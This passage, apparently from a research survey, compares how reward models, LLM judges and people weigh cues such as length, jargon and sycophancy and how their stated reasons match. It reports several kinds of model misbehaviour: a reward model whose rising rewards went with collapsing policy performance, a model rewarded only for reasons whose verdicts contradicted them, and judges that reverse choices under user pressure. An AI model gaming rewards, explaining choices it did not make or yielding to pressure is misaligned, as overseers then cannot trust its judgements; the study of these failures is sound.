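Recovered weights can test whether people and models give cues the same weight, but the result depends on which cues researchers measure and how those cues vary together. If the more accurate response is also the longer one in every recorded pair, weights of 1.2 for accuracy and 0.3 for length predict exactly the same choices as 0.3 and 1.2, or 1.5 and 0, however many such pairs researchers collect. Fitting methods often penalise large weights, as Cao and colleagues' does, and this penalty would give the two cues equal weights.

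The 87 attributes in *JudgeProfile* include verbosity, elaboration, detail level and depth, which presumably overlap a lot, so their individual weights are hard to interpret. High reliability doesn't solve this, since the same attributes overlap in both halves of the data.

The relationship between cues also varies across datasets. Choosing the more verbose response matched the label 79% of the time in one of Cao and colleagues' datasets and 27% in another. A person's weights should therefore be compared with a model's only when both have judged the same pairs.

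Unmeasured cues can also distort the weights of the cues a study does measure. Suppose a person's rating rises by 5 points for each standard deviation of completeness and doesn't depend on length. If length and completeness have a correlation of 0.8, a study that measures only length will give it a weight of 4 points per standard deviation.

Part of the large length weight that Chen and colleagues found may reflect how factual and informative the answers seemed. People perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and the study had no good text measure of either quality. A reward model could have the same recovered weight because it responds to length itself. It would then reward a response padded with empty sentences even if people would not. Counterfactual pairs, which change one cue and keep the rest fixed, can distinguish these cases.

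Even with perfect measurements, a judge whose choices fit a weighted sum of cues may not be adding them up. For this reason, the psychologist Paul Hoffman called linear models of judgement "paramorphic" in 1960. He borrowed the term from mineralogy, where it describes a change in crystal structure that leaves the chemical composition the same.

The weights of 1.2, 0.3 and 0.6 from the earlier example illustrate his point. Imagine a second person who compares accuracy first, considers tone only if accuracy is equal, and considers length only if tone is also equal. This person never adds anything up, but because 1.2 is more than 0.3 and 0.6 combined, the response they prefer has the higher weighted sum in every possible pair.

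The two people differ only in how consistently they choose. If a response is more accurate but shorter and less friendly, its weighted sum is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the first person would pick it 57% of the time and the second would always pick it. Researchers could tell them apart by observing their repeated choices on pairs like this one, where the cues conflict.

Some evidence suggests that real judges don't follow a fixed weighted sum. Chen and colleagues found that people gave length more weight when the prompt was long or the topic controversial. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) studied reward models trained on Anthropic's preference data with four extra cues, including length and toxicity. They report that single cues had weak effects but interactions between cues influenced what the models learned. Cao and colleagues' formula correctly predicted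 about 82% of judges' choices, but they caution that its weights describe behaviour, not internal computation.

The attribute answers in *JudgeProfile* do not necessarily reveal the intermediate judgements behind a choice, because the judges gave them in response to separate questions. A judge that can identify which response is clearer may not have assessed clarity when it picked a winner.

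## Experiments that change one feature of a response

To test whether length itself raises a response's score, a researcher can lengthen a response without changing anything else and have a reward model score both versions. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. If they differ only in length, any gap between their scores must come from length rather than from the facts or detail that longer responses usually contain. People can judge the same pair, so researchers can compare how length affects them with how it affects the reward model.

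Writing the pairs is the hard part. A language model can produce thousands of them cheaply, but it usually also changes features it wasn't told to change.

### Rewriting a response twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to use such imperfect rewrites. The quantity they wanted to measure is

effect of a cue = average of [R(x, y with the cue) − R(x, y without the cue)]

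where R is the reward model's score, x is the prompt, and the two versions of response y are otherwise identical. Statisticians call this an average treatment effect, and a drug trial estimates the same kind of quantity. A dataset contains only one version of each response, so researchers have to create the other.

Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rewrite text so that only one feature changed, for example by making a review negative. GPT-4o often corrected spelling mistakes as well, so comparing the original with the rewrite would mix the effect of the feature with the effect of better spelling. They therefore had GPT-4o rewrite its own rewrite to restore the original feature, and compared the two rewritten versions. Both have corrected spelling, so its effect cancels out.

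The researchers tested this on a feature that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. Its first rewrite, which started with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. The second rewrite, which started with a vowel again and still had no typos, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the dataset, the false penalty grew as the researchers added more typos, but the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

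Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on whether GPT-4o is adding or removing the cue, and they must change the score by the same amount whether or not the cue is present. Spelling corrections plausibly satisfy both assumptions, but changes in length may not, because a language model may add facts whenever it lengthens a response and drop them whenever it shortens one. The second rewrite would not remove that error, and the measured effect of length would include the effect of the extra facts.

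For several leading reward models, simple comparisons of existing responses with and without a cue showed much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and smaller effects for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. They also tested a model from the developer NCSOFT that was designed to correct several biases in an earlier reward model, including a bias towards length. Measured by double rewriting, the improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the new model may have started to penalise complexity.

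### Five cues, judged by people and models

A small effect of length on a reward model is human-like only if length has a similar effect on people. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected the human data for this comparison in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They used double rewriting to make pairs for five cues: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They call a response vague if it touches on many points without giving detail on any.

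People judged 100 pairs for each cue, with three judgements per pair. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare AI responses. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they mostly used questions that people had written about language-processing research.

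Four reward models and three LLM judges evaluated the same pairs. The reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures. Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the version with more of the cue. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's pick differs from the human majority's. For example, if people and a model each picked the longer version in half the pairs, but never in the same pairs, their skews would match and miscalibration would be 100%.

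On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed in over 50% of cases for jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% for list structure. The table shows the skews and the number of pairs on which all three annotators agreed, which is calculated from the paper's agreement rates. Those rates exclude pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split.

| Cue | Reward models picked the version with more of it | People picked the version with more of it | All three annotators agreed |
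|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 14 of 89 pairs |
| List structure | 89.5% | About the same | 40 of 95 pairs |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 29 of 91 pairs |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 19 of 85 pairs |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | 56 of 98 pairs |

The agreement rates in the last column make miscalibration hard to interpret. On length and sycophancy, all three annotators agreed less often than the quarter of the time expected from coin tosses. That comparison is slightly harsh because annotators could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity rarer. A reward model can hardly be expected to match a majority verdict that might have gone the other way with three different annotators.

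The low miscalibration for structure is also weak evidence that reward models judge individual pairs the way people do. If two judges each picked the list in 89.5% of pairs, but chose their exceptions at random, they would disagree on about 19% of pairs. The reward models disagreed with the annotators on 15%, which is only a little better. Both strongly preferred lists, but there is little sign that they rejected lists in the same cases.

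Skew is more informative here because it averages over many noisy judgements. By this measure, reward models and people do weigh jargon and length differently. For both cues, the reward models picked the version with more of the cue about 26 percentage points more often than people did, and the sampling error on the human figures is less than ten points either way. The evidence on vagueness points in the same direction, but the human judges were three of the researchers, who may well have recognised which response they had made vague.

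Chen and colleagues found that length had the largest weight in people's ratings of ordinary answers, possibly because longer answers contained more information. When the rewriter was told to change only the length, people picked the longer version just a third of the time. The participants and questions were different, but this fits with people valuing the information and not the length. The reward models picked the longer version 60% of the time, a fairly mild preference that is consistent with the small effects Reber and colleagues measured. The gap between people and the models comes at least as much from people avoiding padding as from the models favouring it.

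That conclusion depends on how well the rewrites isolated length. In the paper's example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise is expanded to recommend 30 minutes a day, mention cortisol, and use phrases like "muscular fortification", which adds facts and jargon as well as words. The structure pairs are also in doubt because the appendix prints the instruction for removing sycophancy in place of the one for removing list structure. This is presumably a copying error in the paper, but if the researchers used that instruction, both versions in those pairs may have contained lists.

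The LLM judges picked the sycophantic version roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models were close to the human rate on sycophancy, and were most miscalibrated on length and vagueness. Evidence that an LLM judge has a particular bias therefore doesn't show that reward models that output a score share it, or vice versa.

### Traces of the cues in the training data

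To find out where the reward models' preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork pairs the models were trained on. When only one response in a pair contained a list, that response was labelled as preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon.

The figure for jargon contrasts sharply with the 20.9% of controlled pairs in which people picked the more technical version. The two figures come from different annotators, but also from different kinds of comparison. In ordinary data, a response with technical terms may also be more expert or more precise, and a person can prefer it despite the jargon. The labels don't record that reason, so a reward model trained on them has only a slight correlation between jargon and winning to learn from. Bharadwaj and colleagues add that people may notice a cue more when a rewrite isolates it.

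The labels don't explain the preference for length as easily. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation between each cue and people's choices was about the same in the training data as on the controlled pairs, where people mostly rejected the longer version. Some of the reward models' preferences may therefore have come from something other than the labels.

Averaged over the five cues, having more of a cue had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. On average, then, the model favored responses with more of a cue and people slightly disfavored them, so the model was not exaggerating a human preference. The paper describes the cues as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences than of people's, which is right about the size of the correlations but misleading because their signs differ. The average also doesn't reflect every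 cue, since people clearly liked lists.

### Retraining against shortcuts

If a reward model has learned a shortcut, developers can try to remove it by training on counterfactual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response showed a cue and had GPT-4o add the cue to the rejected response. They then trained the reward model further to prefer the original chosen response over the altered one, using 500 to 1,000 new examples for each cue.

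Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness, where it fell by 22.7 points (95% interval 9.4 to 36.0), and jargon, where it fell by 17.0 (2.9 to 31.1). The fall of 3.4 points for length could easily be due to chance. Miscalibration rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy, but these changes could also be due to chance.

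Those two rises make sense because the response with the cue loses in every new training example, so the model learns to score the cue lower in general. This helps when the model had overvalued the cue, as with jargon. But the reward models already picked lists about as often as people did, so training them against lists moved them away from the human rate.

Even where the skew improved, the models may not have learned to judge the cue as people do. After training against length, jargon and vagueness together, the models picked the more technical version in just over 23% of pairs, down from 47.5% and close to the human 20.9%. Miscalibration for jargon fell by 15.1 points, from over 50% to about 35% or more. Two judges who picked jargon at those rates but independently of each other would disagree on about 34% of pairs. The models seem to have learned how often people choose jargon, but not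 in which pairs. The annotators agreed so little with one another, though, that there may not be much of a pattern to learn from these pairs.

Scores on RewardBench fell by only about 0.9% on average after the combined training. A reward model's response to jargon can therefore change by half while its benchmark score stays almost the same, which is direct evidence that outcome accuracy is a poor indicator of the cues behind its choices.

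Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use counterfactuals to decide how much each training example should count, instead of adding new examples. Simple rules rewrite the chosen response to neutralise its formatting, wordiness, tone or stock phrases, while keeping its main content. During training, the current reward model scores both versions. If the rewrite changes the score gap a lot, or makes the rejected response win, the method gives the original pair less weight:

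weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

where sensitivity combines the average change in the score gap with a penalty for reversed choices. Liu and colleagues recalculate the weights as training proceeds, because a pair that is harmless early on may encourage a shortcut later. When they fixed the weights before training, the resulting model did worse than one trained in the ordinary way.

The full method raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. In those hard pairs, judging by style favors the wrong response, so the gain suggests the models came to rely less on style.

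A reward model that relies less on style does not necessarily judge more like a person. The researchers chose which properties to treat as irrelevant, but some of those properties matter to people. Formatting accounted for some of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, and the annotators in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* picked the more structured response almost nine times out of ten. A reward model that ignored formatting completely might judge content better, but it would differ from those annotators on a cue that clearly affected their choices.

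### Biases that people and reward models share

The experiments so far looked for differences between people and models. Shared mistakes could be evidence of similarity. People and models can reach the same correct answer by different methods, but if both make the same unusual mistake, they are more likely to share a method. However, the model may instead have learned the mistake from the large amount of human writing in its training data.

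Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, looked for human-like biases in ten reward models. They gave each model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every possible one-token answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. They repeated the procedure with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

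The wording affected whether scores varied more among positive or negative words. For "best", scores rose more steeply with sentiment among positive words than among negative ones in nine of the ten models. For "worst", the slope was steeper among negative words on average, but in only five of the ten models. Christian and colleagues compare this with a human framing effect. People asked which of two holidays they would prefer tend to pick the one with more good features, but when asked which they would cancel, they focus on bad features and may name the same holiday.

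This is not strong evidence of a shared bias. Preferring one holiday and cancelling the other are the same decision, so people who give inconsistent answers are making a mistake. But asking for the best thing ever and asking for the worst are different questions with different right answers. Even a perfectly consistent judge would need to distinguish degrees of badness when asked for the worst thing, and could mostly ignore them when asked for the best.

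The reward models also tended to score common words higher. All ten did so for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Positive words are more common in English, so the researchers repeated the analysis with sentiment held fixed. The effect then appeared in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst".

Christian and colleagues compare reward models' preference for common words with the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. The models' preference may have a simpler cause. The underlying language model assigns common words a higher probability, and the researchers suggest that some of this tendency may survive preference training. The bias would look much the same as in people, even if nothing in the network corresponds to growing fond of something familiar.

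The researchers compared the models' rankings with a human ranking from EloEverything, a website where people had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The similarity was modest. The average correlation between a model's ranking and the human one was 0.29 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order), so they put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order, where chance would give 50%. The average correlation between two reward models was 0.55, or about 78% of pairs in the same order.

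Reward models resembled one another more than they resembled people. Out of about 7,500 items, visitors to the site ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" ranked around 203rd for people and 6,591st for the models. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in rejected responses, so that training a model to avoid harm also lowers its scores for the groups themselves.

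The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a slightly different question. The site also doesn't release individual users' choices, so nobody knows how closely two people's rankings would match. Without knowing that, we can't confidently call 0.29 low.

### What reward models inherit from their base models

The rankings also depended on the language model that each reward model had started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated this in a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, using a psychological word list that distinguishes agency (individual achievement and freedom) from communion (relationships with others). Across 27 ways of asking for the best or greatest thing, reward models built on Llama ranked words such as "success" higher than those built on Gemma did, and words such as "love" and "friends"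 lower.

The same difference was already present in the language models before anyone had trained them on preferences. To compare two language models, the researchers took each word's probability under the first (p) and the second (q) and calculated

½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

The first factor stops rare words, which neither model would produce, from dominating the result. In all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, this measure was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love", so Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love".

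The researchers then trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma, using the same preference data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In further runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to reduce the gap. Even that much data did not close the gap between either of these models and one built on Qwen, a model family from Alibaba. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed clearly after more than 630,000 pairs, although that developer's training method is designed to preserve more of the original language model.

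These experiments are some of the best evidence that reward models don't get their way of judging from annotators alone. Both networks learned from the same choices, so the difference between them can't have come from the annotators. The experiments also weaken the inference that a reward model with human-like values uses a human-like process. A reward model that ranks love above success may have had much the same ranking before it saw any preference labels, even if it appears to have learned that ranking from its annotators.

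The evidence is a limited guide to ordinary use because most of it concerns one-word answers to very broad questions. Annotators' choices between full-length responses give a reward model little guidance on how to score such answers. Inherited tendencies may matter less when the model compares, for example, two explanations of a tax rule.

### The same choices for different reasons

To tell whether a model shares the cause of a human bias or only imitates it, a test has to check more than the final bias. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov ran such a test in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (September 2026), using 12 general language models, none of them a reward model. They started from an economic theory of why people spend more in some settings than in others. According to the theory, someone buying jam in a farm shop remembers similar occasions and treats the purchase as a pleasure, so they pay more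 attention to quality and less to price. In a convenience store, they treat the jam as a staple and pay more attention to price and less to quality.

The theory predicts both that choices will change and why, but a model could make the predicted choices for a different reason. Suppose a premium jam costs $3 more than a standard one and scores 4 points higher on quality. In the convenience store, a person values each point at 0.5 and each dollar at 1, so the premium jam's relative value is 2 − 3 = −1 and the person picks the standard one. In the farm shop, the person values each point at 1 and each dollar at 0.5, so the premium jam wins with 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. A model might instead keep the original weights and add a flat bonus of 3.5 to anything labelled premium, which also gives 2.5.

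The person and the model make the same choices in both shops unless the researcher changes the price. In the farm shop, with a price gap of $6, the premium jam scores 4 − 3 = 1 for the person but 2 − 6 + 3.5 = −0.5 for the model.

Sun and colleagues varied prices and qualities in this way across about 140,000 choices between consumer products. They also added cues that suggested either pleasure or practicality, such as paying with a gift card or from a bank account. Like people, all 12 models picked the premium product more often after a cue for pleasure than after a practical one. On average, they were more than twice as likely to pick it.

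The reason for the shift mostly did not match the theory, which predicts less sensitivity to price and more to quality. The researchers could measure both sensitivities in ten of the models, with five kinds of cue each. Only 26% of these combinations of model and cue showed both predicted changes, while 12% showed the opposite of both and 62% showed one but not the other. If each sensitivity had risen or fallen at random, about 25% would have shown both predicted changes.

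All the models measured preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue, so they weren't choosing at random. The cues had the most effect when the choice was otherwise close, as the theory predicts. The models also picked the premium product more often when earlier examples in the prompt suggested pleasure. But a model could learn from human writing that people buy better things as treats, and reproduce that pattern without changing how it weighs price against quality.

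Sun and colleagues conclude that language models and people decide by different mechanisms. This goes a little further than the experiment supports, because they did not give people the same questions. The human side of the comparison comes from the theory and earlier studies, so a mismatch could also mean that the theory is wrong about people. The researchers accept that similar behaviour would not have proved a shared mechanism either, and they recommend intervening on the models' internal activity to settle the matter.

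In one exception, four Qwen models changed their weighting as the theory predicts when the cue directly described a focus on enjoying the product or on completing the purchase, but only if they reasoned in writing before answering. Written reasoning had no consistent effect with the other cues. This suggests that combining a direct cue with written reasoning could bring a model closer to the human pattern.

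## Written reasons compared with human reasons

Some preference datasets include annotators' reasons for their choices, which researchers can compare directly with the reasons that generative reward models and LLM judges write. This can reveal intermediate judgements that cue weights leave out, such as whether a judge detected that a response broke a word limit. But matching reasons are evidence of a similar decision process only if they accurately describe how the choices were made, and both people's and models' explanations can be wrong.

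### Counting the reasons that match

Alibaba's Qwen team made perhaps the most direct comparison so far in February 2026. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, introduced a measure called Rationale Consistency, which is roughly the share of people's reasons that a model also gives. (This is a different group from the one that built ArmoRM.)

The human reasons came from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which several expert annotators commented on each pair of responses. GPT-5 split the comments on each pair into single points. It kept specific criticisms and dropped vague or subjective remarks, duplicates, and points on which annotators contradicted one another. The final set has 1,000 pairs with three to seven points each, 4.4 on average. The researchers read 93 of the results and found that they reflected the original comments.

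The model being tested reads the same two responses, lists its five most important reasons, and then picks a winner. A second language model compares the two lists and scores each human point from 0 to 1, depending on how fully one of the tested model's reasons expresses it. Each reason can count towards only one human point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times. The formula is:

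Rationale Consistency = average over all pairs of (S ÷ number of human points)

Here S is the highest total score possible when the two lists are matched one-to-one. For one pair of short stories, people made three points. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash partly expressed one of them, for a score of 0.25, and missed the other two, so its result for that pair was 0.25 ÷ 3, or 8.3%. The formula counts only the human points that the model recovers, so a mistaken reason is not penalized except by taking up a place on the list.

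In another example, a user asked for adverts for a product called Tips. The adverts had to convey that playing in advance relieves stress and keep to a "count limit" of 100. Response A offered slogans with hashtags, and response B offered three labelled options. The annotators preferred B. They said that A leaves out the product's name, that hashtags don't suit an advert, and that A's slogans run over 100 characters, but also that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

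The OpenAI models o3-mini and o3 both picked B, so both get full marks for outcome accuracy. The reasons o3-mini gave included that B described its adverts as under 100 characters, used emoji and labelled each option. None of these matched a human point, because o3-mini relied on B's own claim about length without checking either response. The reasons o3 gave included that A broke the limit and left out the product name, and that B left out the phrase. These matched three of the four human points, or 75%.

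### How to read a score of 0.4

Wang and colleagues tested 19 language models released over the previous year, and the best scored only about 0.4 on Rationale Consistency. Models with similar outcome accuracy often had very different scores. For example, o3-mini's score was almost 50% lower than o3's, and Gemini 3 Flash scored well below Gemini 3 Pro.

Wang and colleagues call the low scores of models like o3-mini "deceptive alignment", meaning that a reward model gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. The term is confusing because in AI safety it usually refers to a model that behaves well during training to hide different goals. The experiments don't test for intent to deceive, and o3-mini's reasons for choosing B look superficial rather than dishonest.

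The measure seems to rank models consistently. When the researchers replaced the language model that matches the reasons with a stronger one, the scores hardly changed (R² = 0.983). The ranking was also similar on 207 creative-writing pairs they collected with a different group of annotators (a rank correlation of 0.85). But both matching models were language models, so their agreement doesn't show that a person would match the reasons the same way. The researchers also instructed the matching model to match strictly and favour low scores, which presumably lowers every result.

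It is hard to say whether 0.4 is low, because Wang and colleagues don't report how one annotator's reasons would score against the others'. That human ceiling is probably well below 1. In one of the paper's examples, a user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotised him. The checklist has three criticisms of the first response: it makes an unsupported claim about a minister called Geoffrey Howe, fails to refute the user, and digresses about metaphor. One of the three annotators, whose comment GPT-5 had used in drawing up the checklist, mentioned only the unsupported claim and so would have scored 33%.

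The checklist combines the observations of several people, so a single careful judge may miss many of its points. The limit of five reasons lowers the maximum further on long checklists, since five reasons can match at most 71% of a seven-point checklist. The human ceiling could be close to 0.4 or far above it. Researchers could estimate it by matching each HelpSteer3 annotator's points against those of the other annotators.

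GPT-5's cleanup of the comments also affects what a match means, because it removed subjective remarks and kept criticisms backed by evidence. An annotator who mostly liked one response's tone, but also noticed a factual error in the other, would appear on the checklist as someone who cared about the error. The checklist may therefore be a better guide to considered judgement than to how annotators decided. It also can't show whether a model handles matters of taste as people do, since those were filtered out.

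### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

Generative reward models usually learn from a reward for the right verdict alone. Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models this way, one with 14 billion parameters and one with 30 billion. They then trained two more with a reward that also depended on the reasons:

reward = verdict score × reasons score

The verdict score is 1 if the model picks the response that people preferred and 0 otherwise, so good reasons get no credit when the verdict is wrong. The reasons score is higher when the matching reasons come near the top of the list. For each reason that matches a human point, the method calculates the share of matches among the reasons up to and including that one. It then adds up these shares and divides by the number of human points. If people made four points and the model's first and third reasons match, the score is (1 + 2/3) ÷ 4, or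 0.42. If the fourth and fifth reasons match instead, the score is (1/4 + 2/5) ÷ 4, or 0.16.

Rationale Consistency on HelpSteer3 started at 25%. It rose to 37% with the combined reward but fell to 21% with the reward for verdicts alone, although both kinds of training improved the verdicts about equally. The model trained only on verdicts also began giving less specific reasons. The share that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, but was close to zero with the combined reward.

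The gain was much smaller on the creative-writing pairs, which the models had not trained on. The score there rose from 24% to 25% with the combined reward and fell to 17% with the verdict reward. On this unfamiliar material, the combined reward seems to have mostly prevented a decline and made the reasons only slightly more human-like.

The combined reward also improved verdicts on other benchmarks. On JudgeBench, which tests difficult judgements about knowledge and reasoning, the larger model scored 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% with the verdict reward. The researchers also used each of these two reward models to train another language model. The combined reward led to a higher score in creative writing (69.1% against 62.0%), but the improvement on hard prompts was only about two points, with overlapping margins of error.

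These results suggest that the models learned more than how to phrase their reasons like annotators. A model that has to state which slogan is too long probably has to check the slogans, which helps it pick the better response. However, the improvement doesn't require a human-like process. A checklist of four or five points contains more information about a pair than a label for the winner does, and a model could use that information differently from how people would.

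In one variation, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for its reasons. The model then gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons. A generative reward model can evidently learn to write the reasons people give without basing its verdicts on them.

### Correct choices with the wrong explanation

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reward model's poor reasons predict problems when it is later used to train another model. The paper measured "spurious correctness", the share of a model's correct verdicts whose explanation misses the main reason for the preference. In its example, a user says a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, while the other is cold and clinical. A model that picks the sympathetic response because bullet points are easy to read is spuriously correct.

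Two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost the same outcome accuracy on three benchmarks but very different rates of spurious correctness.

| Benchmark | Outcome accuracy: RRM-32B / Qwen3-14B | Spurious correctness: RRM-32B / Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% / 74.1% | 59.0% / 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% / 87.9% | 36.7% / 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% / 65.2% | 62.4% / 36.9% |

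The researchers then used each reward model to train a smaller language model. Rewards rose steadily in both cases. Performance on tests of maths, science, coding and conversation improved with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B. Rising rewards combined with falling performance are typical of over-optimization.

Lai and colleagues extended the comparison to other reward models, including some they had trained. Outcome accuracy correlated only weakly with the average performance of the resulting language models, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 for a stricter measure, the share of all pairs in which a reward model both picks the right response and gives a matching reason.

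Much of that contrast comes from RRM-32B. For the other six reward models, the scores published by Lai and colleagues give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for outcome accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Matching reasons still predict performance better, but the advantage is much smaller, and six models are too few to estimate it well. The experiment also doesn't establish the paper's claim that bad reasons caused the collapse. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differ in size and training, and differences like these could explain both the poor reasons and the poor results.

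Lai and colleagues also found that rewarding a model only for correct verdicts can make its reasons worse. Training Qwen3-14B this way raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% but also raised spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they rewarded the model only if its verdict was right and its reason matched, accuracy reached 76.3% and spurious correctness fell to 29.2%. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, rewarding verdicts alone left spurious correctness roughly unchanged.

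*R-Align* reveals less about human reasons than *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* does, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, it merged the annotators' comments, with instructions to give objective errors priority over style. For the other two benchmarks, it was given only the label and asked to explain why the preferred response was better. On PPE-Preference, Gemini 3 Pro's own verdict matched the human label in 62.7% of pairs, so over a third of its explanations there justified a choice it would not have made.

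Gemini 3 Pro also decided whether each model's explanation matched the reference. Its own explanations did best, with spurious correctness of 5.6% on HelpSteer3 and under 2% on the other two benchmarks. People who checked 53 of its decisions mostly agreed with them (F1 score of 0.90, where 1 is perfect). Their agreement supports the matching step but doesn't show that the references contain people's real reasons.

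Lai and colleagues accept that the same preference may have several valid reasons. They argue that this matters little in practice, because other strong models such as GPT-5 also gave explanations that mostly matched the references. But models trained on similar text may give similar explanations even if people chose for other reasons.

### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long doubted that people can report why they chose something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position. They cited differences between the stockings that did not exist. (This is not the Wu who wrote the survey of reward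 models.)

The stockings experiment may discredit people's stated reasons less than it seems to, because those reasons could be incomplete without being entirely invented. Someone who examines the pairs from left to right, and keeps the latest one unless it seems worse, will tend to choose the rightmost pair. That person could truthfully say that the last pair seemed at least as good as the others, even if they didn't realise that the order had affected their choice.

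Later researchers disagree about how often people's reports are accurate. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended using verbal reports as data, especially what people say while thinking through a problem. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) cites some recent studies in which people reported quite accurately how much weight they gave each attribute of the options. The highest correlation it cites between reported and actual weights is about 0.80, from a 2025 study by Morris and colleagues. By contrast, the general priorities people stated in PRISM hardly predicted how they weighed the features of AI responses. People may be better at explaining choices between options with clearly listed attributes than choices between two pieces of text.

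Wu had 50 participants, recruited online, each compare 20 pairs of AI responses. After some of their choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked why. In four of the 20 pairs, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Psychologists call the failure to notice such a switch "choice blindness" and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces.

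Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 switches, or 9%. In one case, a participant had picked a response that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then switched it for the other response, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised that response as specific and accurate.

The 91% of switches that went unreported are easy to overinterpret, because many participants seem to have remembered something about their original reasons. In 21% of the switched pairs, the explanation clearly drew on the response the participant had rejected. In another 34.5%, it fitted the response they had originally picked, which was no longer on the page. In the remaining 35.5%, the explanation was too vague to trace to either response. Language models did most of this sorting, although Wu checked the results by hand.

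The experiment shows that a person can read a response, find something to praise, and sincerely offer it as the reason for a choice they never made. An annotator explaining a real choice could do the same, and the written comment would look no different. In Wu's data, explanations of unnoticed switches were about as long as genuine explanations and took about as long to write. The experiment doesn't show how often annotators invent reasons in ordinary work. Participants saw only one response while explaining their choice, whereas professional platforms often keep both in view, and a false statement about what they had chosen may have misled them.

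In a second experiment, Wu tried the same trick on 15 LLM judges, using 200 pairs of responses. Each judge picked a response and explained why, then received a message that calmly said it had picked the other one. Nine of the judges accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. But a language model can look back at its earlier answer in the conversation, which the human participants couldn't do.

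Wu therefore repeated the test with judges that had given only their choice, without an explanation. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the 15 models, with the largest rise in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still almost always noticed the error. Direct pressure was far more effective than a false statement. When the user correctly stated the judge's choice but said that the other response was much better, the typical judge changed its choice in about 91% of cases and argued for the response it had just rejected.

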